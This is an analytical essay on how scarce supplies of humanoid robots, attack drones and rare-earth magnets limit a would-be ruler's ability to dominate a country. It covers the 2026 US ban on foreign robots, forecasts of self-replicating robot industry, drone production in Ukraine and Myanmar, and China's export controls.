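In 2025, a mid-sized country could not have replaced its police with humanoids even if it had bought every one in the world. If IDC's forecast is right, making enough to do so would take about ten weeks of world production in 2030. The forecasts could easily be wrong, since they assume that much larger customers will replace theme parks and laboratories as the main buyers. But the scarcity of robots will probably remain a protection for years rather than decades.

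Assuming one robot per officer is crude, because an officer who works 40 hours a week is on duty less than a quarter of the time. If a robot could work three times as long, only 50,000 would be needed. If half of the robots were also charging or under repair at any moment, the number would rise to 100,000. Current robots would probably do much worse, because their batteries run down quickly and they fall over.

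Cameras, facial recognition software and drones would reduce the number further, since much of police work is finding people. A ruler may also keep most of the human police and replace only the units that face crowds. On the other hand, somebody has to maintain the robots, and the estimate leaves out the army that a ruler would also need to hold a country against serious resistance.

Money would not be much of an obstacle. 150,000 humanoids would cost $2.25 billion at $15,000 each, or $15 billion at $100,000 each. A country of that size could probably find even the larger sum over several years if its ruler's survival depended on it. The bigger limits for now are what the robots can do and whether anyone will sell so many to one buyer without asking why. An order that large would be very hard to hide, so if the robots came from abroad, other governments would have time to object.

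### The American order of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the United States acted to keep new foreign robots out of its market. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its "Covered List" of products that the government considers a threat to national security. The FCC, which regulates equipment that uses radio signals, must authorise most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them in the country, and it cannot authorise products on the list. It also added foreign-produced power inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses.

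In its notice, the FCC (2026) cites two objections to the robots from a group of national security agencies convened by the White House. The first is dependence on foreign supply, which another government could disrupt. The second is that someone could "remotely commandeer" the robots or use them to spy on Americans. The agencies raised similar concerns about inverters, which foreign firms might be able to switch off remotely. According to The Straits Times' *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI build-out*, officials also wanted to avoid a repeat of China's use of rare-earth minerals as leverage.

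The ban covers more than Chinese humanoids. It applies to mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (about two kilograms) and have a sensor, a data connection and controlling software, according to *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. These include robot dogs, warehouse vehicles and some household cleaning robots. The ban excludes factory arms fixed to the floor, as well as connected cars and drones, which are covered by separate rules.

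A robot is exempt from the ban only if it is made in the United States and American parts account for more than 65% of the cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Japanese and German parts count as foreign, just as Chinese parts do. But the order does not ban components sold on their own, so an American maker can still import Chinese actuators if the finished robot meets the threshold.

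The order also leaves large gaps. It applies only to new models, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). People can keep the robots they have, and shops can keep importing and selling models that the FCC has already authorised, although the FCC can revoke those authorisations. The order does not affect purchases by the federal government.

Foreign makers can apply to the Department of War (the US defence department) for an exemption. They must apply by 1 January 2028 and submit plans to expand in the United States, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment. The first two exemptions went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robot lawnmowers, and ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026). Neither exemption has an end date, but each depends on the company keeping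 to its plan. For inverters, the Department of Homeland Security can grant exemptions too.

Later exemptions suggest that few American companies' robots are fully American-made. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists companies from California, Colorado, New York and Oregon among the recipients. A robot that met the 65% rule would not have needed an exemption, so these companies presumably build their robots abroad or use too many foreign parts.

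On 28 October 2026 President Donald Trump followed the order with a proclamation, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026). According to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026), the investigation behind it found that the United States imports most types of robots and components. The proclamation calls for trade talks, with a report to the president within 180 days, and imposes no tariffs. Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026) notes that the proclamation also raises the possibility of paying companies to build in the United States, and that American factories have unused capacity.

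### Whether the order spreads control or moves it

The order could spread control of robots among more countries. If it creates an American robot industry, buyers anywhere would have an alternative to China, and neither government could deny robots to everyone. It would also make it harder for China to interfere with robots in American homes and warehouses. However, the order does little to weaken China's own position. Kangyuxiao Li, a Morningstar analyst, told CBS News that the ban would not materially slow Chinese development, because China has a huge manufacturing base and other export markets.

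Inside the United States, the order mostly moves control to the federal government. One department decides which foreign robots Americans may buy. Its decisions are final, and it can withdraw an exemption if the company breaks its promises. Companies and state governments will have fewer suppliers to choose from, at least until new American factories open, while the order does not restrict what the federal government itself can buy. This arrangement makes sense if the threat is a foreign power. But it would also give a president or defence secretary who wants a loyal force of robots more leverage over the companies that make them.

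The government could have divided control at home by giving another body a say in exemptions, or by requiring someone outside the executive branch to approve large federal orders. The ban on inverters comes a little closer to dividing control, since either of two departments can grant an exemption, but both answer to the president.

The order is also weak evidence about what happens when a supplier withholds robots, because the buyer was the one who refused to trade. Nobody has tried to stop a government from replacing its police with robots by cutting off the supply. China's foreign ministry promised "all measures necessary" to defend its companies in response to the American ban. If those measures included an embargo on robot parts, it would be the first real test of how quickly another country could manage without them.

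### Robots that build more robots

All of this assumes that the supply of robots grows about as fast as the output of an ordinary industry. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that the supply could eventually grow much faster. Today, the need for workers limits how fast industry can grow, because factories can make more machines but not more workers. If robots could do all the physical work, that limit would disappear, since they could build factories that make more robots, which could build more factories.

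Forethought describes three stages:

1. **AI directs human workers.** People wear cameras and microphones, and AI gives them instructions. Forethought thinks that better workers, better-run companies and office workers moving into manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold.
2. **Robots run the factories.** Robots and other machines gradually take over the manual work until they can reproduce the whole system without people. No single robot copies itself. A network of factories makes the parts for the machines that make the next factories.
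3. **Machines become very small.** Tiny machines might copy themselves much faster, as bacteria reproduce faster than large animals.

The second stage matters most for a ruler who wants an army of robots. Forethought makes two rough estimates of how long the first doubling would take. The simpler one compares a factory's annual output with the value of its buildings and machines. American manufacturing produces about half the value of its equipment each year, so replacing all of it would take roughly two years. Good AI management could shorten this to a year or less.

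The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night under expert direction might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would also have to build new factories, which takes longer and costs more, so Forethought lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, then shortens it to allow for cheap AI labour. It concludes more loosely that the time would be a few years, rather than months or decades. By comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

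Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the following three would take three months each. After five and a quarter years, there would be 512 times as many robots. Forethought thinks doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days, citing rats and fruit flies as examples of complex things that can multiply that quickly. It calls its note rough and says it has less confidence than usual in the methods.

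Binder estimates a similar starting speed with a more careful method. He uses the US government's tables of what 402 industries buy from each other, which show, for example, how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter needs. If machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. The real build-out would start more slowly because there would be few robots at first. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then two years to double again, and robot production to reach tens of millions a year within a few years. At ten million a year, making the 150,000 robots in the policing estimate would take less than a week.

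### What could slow it down

Both estimates start from the point when AI can do human work competently, including physical work. Binder says current systems are not close to this, and the humanoids Reuters describes are even further away. The growth rates don't show when this growth would start. If machines remain unreliable at repairs, wiring or mining for another 20 years, the supply of robots will grow at the ordinary pace until then.

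The main objection is that physical production will run into bottlenecks even after capable AI arrives. A factory needs land, ore, electricity, permits and thousands of different parts, and the slowest of these can hold up the rest. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine arguments against very fast growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It concludes that most are unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted, partly because physical bottlenecks remain an open question. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* argues that a solar-powered factory must collect the energy needed to build its successor, which sets a minimum doubling time.

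Binder has reasonable answers to several of these. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because workers freed from the other 19 could do that task. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in mineral prices would not slow growth much. Switching from fossil fuels to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. A country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them.

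His answers are weaker when someone deliberately withholds an input. The tables record what industries bought from each other when sellers were willing to sell. A factory can absorb a tenfold rise in the price of a small part, but it stops if the only supplier refuses to sell. Control over critical parts could therefore delay a robot build-out considerably, especially in the first few years, before the builder can make everything domestically.

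That protection would weaken with every doubling, because a growing robot economy could build its own version of whatever it lacked. It would also favour countries that already have large industries. According to Wu, China had more than 2 million industrial robots at work in 2024, about 4.5 times as many as Japan, which had the second most. Davidson and MacAskill discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?* whether authoritarian states could win the race to build industry even if they lose the race to build the most capable AI.

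A country that needed three years to work around a cutoff of parts would fall behind its rival. If the rival's output doubled every year, it would grow eightfold in that time. And once a ruler controlled a robot industry that could make all of its own components, foreign suppliers could no longer limit its production by withholding parts.

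## Attack drones in Ukraine and Myanmar

Humanoid soldiers are still experimental, but both sides in the war in Ukraine use small attack drones in enormous numbers. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers into a target while watching live video from its camera. Some cost only a few hundred dollars, and hundreds of Ukrainian companies make drones. This makes small attack drones a good test of whether spreading control over weapons protects people from domination.

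Plotters have long seized power without drones, using rifles and control of a radio station. But cheap drones can change how well the weaker side in a conflict resists. Ukraine uses them against a larger invader, and armed groups in Myanmar use them against the generals who overthrew the elected government.

### How drone production spread in Ukraine

RUSI, a London defence research institute, estimates that Ukraine made 3,000 to 5,000 drones in 2022 and more than 2.2 million in 2024. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the country made 10 million a year and was aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). But independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production* put output at about 4 million in 2025 and expect 5 or 6 million in 2026.

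Official figures may be higher partly because they describe what factories could make or plan to make. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) gives a capacity of more than 8 million FPV drones a year. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) reports a plan for 8 to 9 million in 2026, not counting bombers and interceptors. Factories make only as many drones as buyers pay for, but orders have grown quickly. In October 2026 the defence ministry said its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, and deliveries had risen almost 3.7 times. These figures cover only what one buyer ordered and received, although Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) describes them as a rise in production.

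The number of makers also varies by source. *Building the Arsenal*, a report by the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research centre, counts 7 drone manufacturers in 2022, 87 in 2023 and more than 500 in 2024. A later study from the same institute, by Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues, counts more than 900 companies, including makers of unmanned boats and ground vehicles. The security council counts over 160 that make FPV drones. Even by the lowest recent count, no single company could deny drones to the Ukrainian state.

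Production spread so widely partly because a drone's frame is easy to make and most of the other parts come ready-made, so a new company needs little money or equipment. In 2023, army brigades could buy drones directly with a share of local income tax, which gave tiny workshops their first customers. The central government took that money back around the end of the year, but by then the industry had grown. According to the Kyiv Independent, Russian missile and drone strikes have also kept much of the country's production in small workshops.

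Competition keeps prices low. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s top defense market segments more than doubled to $6.8 Billion* (2026) describes many FPV makers with similar products, under constant pressure to cut costs. In April 2026 a fairly large FPV drone cost between 10,000 and 35,000 hryvnias (very roughly $230 to $800), according to vctr.media's *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (2026). But Tollast warns in *Drones* (2025), a RUSI study of supply chains, that quoted production costs often leave out labour, the pilot's equipment and the explosive. Many drones also crash or lose their signal before they reach a target.

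### Why the parts stayed Chinese

Ukrainian companies assembled 95% of the drones that the country's forces received in 2024, according to the defence ministry. But the Snake Island Institute found that in the first five months of that year, 88.9% of imported drone parts by value came from China. The hundreds of companies that assembled drones all depended on China for parts.

Motors show why, because a dedicated hobbyist can build one by hand, but a drone maker needs thousands of identical ones at a low price. Allan Evans, who runs the American drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that Chinese manufacturers have spent 30 years learning to do this. The magnets inside the motors are also mostly Chinese, which is a problem even for countries with large motor industries.

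Drone electronics cost more without Chinese parts. A drone's flight controller is a circuit board that turns the pilot's signals into instructions for the motors, and its speed controllers carry them out. In 2025, Tollast found that a set of these parts that met American rules against Chinese components cost more than $180, while a comparable Chinese set cost $70. Taiwanese companies paid up to ten times as much for video chips that did not come from Chinese suppliers. Some parts are hard to classify as Chinese or non-Chinese, because the European company STMicroelectronics, whose processors are common in flight controllers, now makes some of its chips in China.

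Ukraine's tax law put domestic makers of drone parts at a disadvantage. From 2023, companies could import finished parts without paying value-added tax or customs duty, but they still paid value-added tax on the raw materials for making those parts in Ukraine. Ukrainian suppliers were also stuck in what Savchii and colleagues call a "vicious circle". Drone makers would not place large orders with suppliers that had little capacity, and the suppliers could not afford to expand without large orders.

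The study estimated how much of each part came from Ukrainian makers in late 2025, and how much could come from them a year later:

| Part | Ukrainian share, late 2025 | Possible share a year later | What makers still import |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframes | 85% | 100% | Carbon fibre |
| Radio control links | 70% | 100% | Chips and circuit boards |
| Analogue video transmitters | 55% | 100% | Chips and circuit boards |
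| Flight and speed controllers | 25% | 75% | Chips and most circuit boards |
| Thermal cameras | 14% | 90% | Sensors and lenses |
| Motors | 12% | 50% | Magnets and bearings |

These are rough figures, based on what manufacturers said about their own output and the size of the market. The second column of percentages assumes that they get the orders and money to expand. Ordinary daylight cameras and digital video equipment came almost entirely from abroad. Ukrainian companies also assemble battery packs, but the imported cells inside make up about 80% of the cost, so a part that counts as Ukrainian can still depend on China.

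### What China's export curbs did

China restricted supplies in stages:

- **April 2022:** DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, stopped direct sales to Ukraine and Russia.
- **June 2023:** The Chinese government banned exports of long-range drones weighing more than seven kilograms to both countries.
- **September 2023:** It began to require export licences for many related items, including engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment.
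- **September 2024:** It restricted flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras.

By February 2024, Ukrainian drone makers were reporting that some parts had tripled in price. At a trade fair in Shenzhen in 2025, industry representatives said that suppliers had more than doubled their prices for foreign customers, according to Mezha's *Prices of Chinese drone components have doubled due to China's export controls*, which summarises a Financial Times report. The Snake Island Institute surveyed 30 manufacturers in 2025, and 12 reported delays in deliveries from China.

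But Ukraine's output rose from about 2.2 million drones in 2024 to roughly 4 million in 2025. Some drone makers bought parts through intermediaries in countries such as Poland, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. The head of the Ukrainian drone company Vyriy said that this added only 1% or 2% to the price and that the delays mattered more. Others bought parts from Europe, Taiwan and South Korea, or from new Ukrainian suppliers.

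The curbs also fell far short of an embargo, since 29 of the 30 manufacturers were still importing parts from China. The curbs show that a country can cope with higher prices and irregular deliveries, but they are much weaker evidence of what would happen if China stopped all sales and punished the intermediaries.

The restrictions formally applied to Russia too, but *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says China kept supplying Russia with chips and drone engines. The Snake Island Institute cites reports that Chinese firms sent at least $67 million of parts and materials to sanctioned Russian drone companies in 2023 and 2024. Russian buyers also bought whole production lines. The founder of one Ukrainian company was negotiating to buy all the motors from a Chinese factory that made about 100,000 a month,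 but Russians bought the factory before he closed the deal.

### How long it took to replace Chinese parts

By value, China's share of Ukraine's imported drone parts fell from nearly 90% at the start of 2024 to about 38% in the first half of 2025. Suppliers in the European Union provided most of the rest. Ukraine's reliance on Chinese parts probably fell less than these figures suggest. European parts usually cost more, so China's share must have fallen less by number of parts than by value. Some European sellers may also have been reselling Chinese goods.

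Customs records also seem to miss much of the trade. They show $135 million of imported parts in 2024, or about $62 for each of the 2.2 million drones Ukraine made that year. That is too little for drones that cost several hundred dollars and contained mostly foreign parts.

Other evidence points to progress. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine advances drone production without Chinese components* (2026), summarising a March 2026 New York Times report, says that a year earlier most Ukrainian defence companies could not make the main circuit boards for small attack drones. By the time of the report, Ukraine could make drones without parts imported from China, but this was not yet normal across the industry. In June 2026, manufacturers told RBC-Ukraine that up to 40% of some companies' parts still came from China, and that they could usually find the parts they needed but had trouble getting a steady supply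 (*Ukraine's arms makers reveal the defense sector's most critical shortage*, 2026).

Working around the restrictions of September 2024 therefore took roughly one to two years for finished parts. Ukraine had unusual advantages, including urgent demand, foreign money and hundreds of companies willing to experiment. It also had some warning from earlier restrictions that supplies were at risk.

Raw materials will probably take much longer to replace. *The Drone Supply Chain War*, another study from the Washington institute CSIS, notes that China processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70% of the graphite for batteries. It estimates that even a modest restriction on graphite could disrupt drone assembly within weeks. But a handful of Western factories make the specialised semiconductors in some radio amplifiers and infrared detectors, and those factories also take years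 to expand.

### American restrictions and production

China has also withheld parts from American drone makers. In October 2024 it stopped battery sales to Skydio, the largest American maker of commercial drones, because the company had sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio had to ration its batteries, even though, according to RFE/RL, it had spent years building a supply chain outside China.

The American government had already begun to keep Chinese parts out of its own drones. A defence law for 2020 bars the military from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras or operating software, and the Pentagon keeps a "Blue List" of compliant drones and parts. In December 2025 the FCC extended the policy to the civilian market by adding foreign-made drones and their critical parts to its Covered List, seven months before it added robots. As with the robots, the ban applied only to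 new models.

Domestic production was small when the restrictions tightened. According to Tollast, three leading American makers of small drones were together producing about 48,000 a year in July 2025, roughly 1% of what analysts think Ukraine made that year. American drones were also expensive. In its 2026 budget, the US Army asked for sets of six small drones with a controller and goggles at $34,846 a set, or about $5,800 per drone.

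The United States has since begun to buy drones from Ukraine. On 1 July 2026 Ukraine issued its first export licence for finished combat drones for the US Army, and the Pentagon later ordered 1,320 more from one Ukrainian company. The Kyiv Post reports that two Ukrainian companies that use no Chinese components were chosen to compete for contracts in a Pentagon programme to buy thousands of cheap attack drones. Ukraine was becoming an alternative supplier less than two years after China imposed its broadest restrictions. But the orders are tiny compared with what Ukraine uses, and in late 2025 Tollast thought the country was unlikely to have a surplus soon.

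### Explosives as a separate limit

A drone that attacks by exploding also needs an explosive. Military explosives are made in specialised chemical plants, not drone workshops, and many countries have few or no such plants. The United States, for example, stopped making TNT in 1986 and awarded a contract for a new plant only in 2024. If 8 million drones a year each carried one kilogram of explosive, they would need 8,000 tonnes, on top of what an army needs for its shells, bombs and missiles.

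Artillery shells also need propellant, which burns to drive the shell out of the gun. Battery-powered drones don't need it, which helps explain why they became so important when shells ran short. Ukraine's security council describes FPV drones as a response to the shortage of artillery ammunition in 2023. Russia also ran short that year and turned to North Korea for more.

A shortage of explosives could therefore limit a long war even if drones were plentiful. It offers much less protection against a coup, because armies already have stocks and a plotter would need only a small amount. Myanmar's resistance was able to fight without large factories. AGC Communication News' *MYANMAR. La Giunta perde la superiorità aerea* reports that resistance units combine commercial drone parts, many of them Chinese, with locally made munitions. The groups still ran short of weapons and ammunition, so local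 production did not supply enough for a sustained campaign.

### How Myanmar's resistance gained and lost its advantage

Myanmar's army took power in February 2021 and put down the protests that followed. Many young people left the cities and formed militias called People's Defence Forces, often alongside ethnic armies that had fought the central government for decades. The militias had no air force and few heavy weapons, but they could buy consumer and agricultural drones, mostly through the borders with China and Thailand.

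The conflict monitor ACLED traces the resistance's first use of drones to December 2021, according to NDTV's *The Growing Drone Wars In Myanmar*. ACLED has since recorded more than 2,100 drone strikes by resistance groups in over 600 places. These counts don't measure how much the strikes achieved.

*Misreading Myanmar's War*, published by War on the Rocks, says the resistance had taken about half the country from the army by the end of 2023. It credits the resistance's early use of drones, its ambushes and its high morale, as well as an army that was demoralised and spread too thinly. A surprise offensive by three ethnic armies in late 2023 brought further gains, and a year later some analysts thought the army was close to collapse. These factors all operated at once, so it is hard to say how much the drones alone contributed.

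The war turned in favour of Myanmar's army in 2025, after it had acquired an advanced drone fleet of its own and conscripted tens of thousands of people, which freed its best units to attack. The army also gained defences against drones, including Chinese-made systems, according to a research group of officers who had defected. In July 2026 Myanmar and Russia held a joint exercise that included anti-drone warfare, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar-Russia joint military drills signal need for resistance forces to stay alert*.

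But drones were only part of the reason. According to War on the Rocks, the resistance's internal divisions, its shortage of arms and China's intervention mattered more. China brokered truces between the army and two ethnic armies that had fought alongside the People's Defence Forces. In The Straits Times' *Myanmar’s pro-democracy revolution weakens five years on*, a resistance commander says his side retreated because "we lost in politics", mainly under Chinese pressure. Without the two ethnic armies, the militias lacked expertise, weapons and ammunition.

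The evidence for this diplomatic pressure is much stronger than the evidence for a cut in the supply of drones. China was in a strong position to restrict supplies because so many drones and parts came from Chinese companies or crossed its border. But resistance groups were still using Chinese-made parts in September 2026, so any restrictions had not cut them off completely. The loss of allies probably hurt these groups more than any shortage of drone parts.

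The advantage has continued to shift. On 10 September 2026, six resistance drones attacked an air base that shares a runway with Mandalay's international airport. State media said the military had intercepted all six without damage, but the airport was still closed two days later. The same month, Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region* reported that an ethnic army was electronically bringing down the military's drones near a base it had surrounded. But according to ACLED, air power remains the military's clearest advantage over the resistance.

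### Who gains when weapons production spreads

The wars in Ukraine and Myanmar suggest that cheap drones help the weaker side resist. Ukraine used them to make up for a shortage of shells, and its security council attributes 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones, though this is one side's claim. In Myanmar, drones let militias strike from the air, which almost only the army could do before. In both countries, people used civilian technology to resist before a government could buy or build drones for them on a large scale.

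This protection can be temporary, because a stronger opponent can buy the same technology. Myanmar's army took several years to catch up, but then it had drones in addition to its aircraft, artillery and conscripts. Ukraine has kept up with a larger enemy partly because it is a state, with tax revenue, an army and foreign governments that pay for weapons. A resistance movement without these would find it much harder to replace its losses year after year.

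Drones are also better at destroying things than at governing. They can stop an army from moving safely, but they cannot guard a ministry, arrest opponents or run a town. Myanmar's generals needed tens of thousands of conscripts to retake territory even after acquiring drones. For now, a ruler with a large drone fleet still needs many soldiers and police officers to control a country, and these people can refuse orders.

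More capable software would let a ruler manage with fewer loyal drone operators, as it would with robots. Some drones can already lock on to a target and steer themselves towards it, but Tollast found that only a small percentage of those in use in Ukraine could. Resistance groups could use the same software, particularly if it were free to download, but they would still need drones, explosives and places to work.

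Spreading production also makes a private army harder to notice. Davidson and colleagues argue that building one is slow and visible, which is true of tanks and warships but much less so of drones that a few people can assemble from mail-order parts in a rented workshop. The attack near Mandalay, which resistance groups carried out against a military government, shows how much disruption a handful of drones can cause. Plotters could use the same method against an elected government.

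Hundreds of companies make Ukraine's drones, but one military command controls most of them. If the government turned against its own citizens, competition among its suppliers would do little to stop it. The variety of drones might make it harder for one saboteur to take over the whole fleet, unless drones from different makers shared the same flaw. Tollast notes that some Ukrainian flight controllers closely resemble a popular Chinese model and use similar chips.

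Restrictions on foreign drones could also affect who can resist. Myanmar's militias began with drones made for photographers and farmers, which they could buy because there was a large civilian market. A government that shuts out foreign drones makes its own forces less dependent on China. But unless domestic makers fill the gap, drones will be scarcer and more expensive for civilians, and the government will have most of them.

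## Rare-earth magnets and China's export licences

The motors in most drones and robots contain permanent magnets made with rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar metals. China makes nearly all of these magnets, and since April 2025 its government has required exporters to get a licence for many of them. The licence requirement disrupted supply much more than China's curbs on drone parts, which raised prices in Ukraine but did not stop most supplies. At least one large American car plant ran out of magnets and had to close temporarily.

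### What the magnets do

A permanent magnet keeps its magnetic field without an electric current. In a typical drone motor, current runs through coils of copper wire and turns them into temporary magnets, which push and pull on permanent magnets fixed to the part that spins. Stronger permanent magnets give a motor more turning force for the same size and weight, so a drone can carry more or fly for longer. Robots also need small, light motors, because the motors have to fit inside the limbs and the shoulder has to lift the weight of the motor in the elbow.

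The most widely used strong magnets combine neodymium, iron and boron, often with some praseodymium. Heat can weaken them permanently, so makers add a little dysprosium or terbium to magnets for motors that run hot. Motors with rare-earth magnets use about 20–40% less energy than ordinary ones, according to the International Energy Agency's report *Rare earth elements*.

A ruler would need new magnets mainly to build a large force of machines or keep one running for years, and even then the amounts are small. An electric car's drive motor contains two to four kilograms of magnets. If a humanoid robot needed as much, the 150,000 robots in the policing estimate would contain 300 to 600 tonnes, at most about 1% of the 57,000 tonnes China exported in 2025. Smugglers or a friendly government could plausibly supply that much.

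### From mine to magnet

Making a magnet takes four main steps:

1. **Mining.** Companies crush hard rock and concentrate the minerals in it, or pump a salt solution through clay to dissolve the rare earths. The clays, mostly in southern China and Myanmar, are rich in dysprosium and terbium.
2. **Separation.** Chemical plants split the mixture into individual elements. These are so alike that the liquid has to go through dozens or even hundreds of stages.
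3. **Metal making.** Plants turn the separated oxides into metal, often by passing a current through molten salt, and then mix the metal with iron and boron.
4. **Magnet making.** Factories grind the alloy to powder, press it into shape and heat it until the grains fuse, which is called sintering. They then cut, coat and magnetise the pieces.

China's share of the supply chain rises from mining to magnet-making. In 2024 it mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% of them and made 94% of sintered magnets. According to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), its share of refining has since fallen to 85% because of new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia.

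Geology explains only part of China's lead in magnet production. China has about half of the world's known rare-earth reserves, and Brazil has almost a quarter. In 2005, China and Japan each made about half of the world's sintered magnets, but Japan's share has since fallen to around 5%. China gained its lead through cheap energy and land, research grants and a dense network of companies that make the furnaces, grinders and presses used to make magnets.

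Within China, two state-owned groups hold all the mining quotas, and since 2025 companies have had to log every movement of rare earths in a government database. A government that wants to withhold magnets needs this kind of oversight, because otherwise producers could sell them secretly.

China's own supply is vulnerable, however, because it relies on ore from Myanmar. Myanmar mined over 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, mostly in Kachin State, and sent the ore to China for refining. The border closed at the end of that year and reopened only gradually in 2025.

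### The licences of 2025 and 2026

China had already restricted rare earths in 2010 with quotas and licences, and some prices rose as much as tenfold. The World Trade Organization later ruled against the restrictions, and China removed them.

On 4 April 2025, soon after President Trump announced tariffs on imports from around the world, China began requiring export licences for seven elements, including dysprosium, terbium and samarium, and for magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply in April and May. Ford had to close the Chicago factory that makes its Explorer because it had no magnets, according to *China produce 94% din magneții permanenți ai lumii*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's summary of a BBC report. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, described the company's supply as hand to mouth. Other carmakers in the United States and Europe also cut production or stopped some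 lines.

China then granted licences and exports recovered over the following months, but prices outside the country stayed high. In 2026 the IEA found that dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. Manufacturers can afford such prices, since a tripling of rare-earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. Ford had closed its factory because it could not get the magnets.

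Some magnet makers tried to replace the restricted elements with holmium, another rare earth, but on 9 October 2025 China restricted holmium too, along with four other elements. It also announced controls on processing equipment and a licensing rule for companies anywhere in the world. From December, they would have needed a Chinese licence to sell a product if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of its value, or if it was made with Chinese rare-earth technology.

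The IEA estimates that full enforcement would have put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, about a thousand times the value of the rare-earth market. This is a worst case, because it assumes that China would refuse every licence and counts the full price of every car, phone or aircraft that contains one of these magnets.

In November 2025, after Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026, a day before the pause was due to end, the commerce ministry extended it to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The pause never covered the April 2025 licence requirements, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

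China also still prohibits exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to the US military or for American military purposes. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research institute, confirms this in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*.

| Chinese export control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths and magnets that contain them | In force since April 2025 |
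| Ban on dual-use goods for the US military | In force |
| Five more rare earths, processing equipment and foreign-made goods | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Paused until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for certain robots and robot joints | Due to start on 29 December 2026 |

UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026) describes export licences for robots that would extend China's control from the magnets to the finished joints that contain them.

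The United States is also restricting the trade. From 1 January 2027 the Pentagon will tighten its limits on buying certain magnets made with rare earths mined or refined in China, even if they were later processed in a third country. Defence companies have asked for exemptions, according to UA.News' *Pentagon to restrict Chinese minerals for weapons*, which summarises a report in the South China Morning Post. An industry association says approving a new source of processed material can take up to two years.

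### Mines, refineries and magnet plants elsewhere

Outside China and Myanmar, mines produce about 45% of the magnet rare earths that the rest of the world uses. Refineries there produce about 20%, and magnet plants only 14%. The IEA lists dozens of projects that could raise these shares by 2035. Some of the largest are:

| Step | Project | New output by 2035, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Lynas, Mount Weld, Australia | 21,300 |
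| Mining | Arafura, Nolans, Australia | 17,000 |
| Mining | MP Materials, Mountain Pass, United States | 11,000 |
| Refining | Lynas, Malaysia | 17,200 |
| Refining | Iluka, Eneabba, Australia | 13,500 |
| Refining | Tronox, Hamilton, United States | 12,000 |
| Magnets and alloys | Vulcan Elements, United States | 7,000 |
| Magnets and alloys | Noveon Magnetics, United States | 5,600 |
| Magnets and alloys | MP Materials, "10X" plant, United States | 4,900 |
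| Magnets and alloys | Star Group, Vietnam | 4,900 |
| Magnets and alloys | Neo Performance Materials, Estonia | 2,800 |

The mining and refining tonnages cover all rare earths, including many that are of no use in magnets. Some of this capacity already exists in an early form. In 2025, MP Materials opened a magnet plant in the United States and Neo opened one in Estonia. Other projects still need money, permits or customers, and new mines take about eight years on average.

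If every announced magnet and alloy project succeeded, they would make around 57,000 tonnes in 2035, about as much as China exported in 2025. But the IEA expects demand outside China to grow by half in the meantime. The projects would also use only a third of the rare earths that mines outside China could produce by then, so countries could have plenty of ore and still have to send it to China to be made into magnets.

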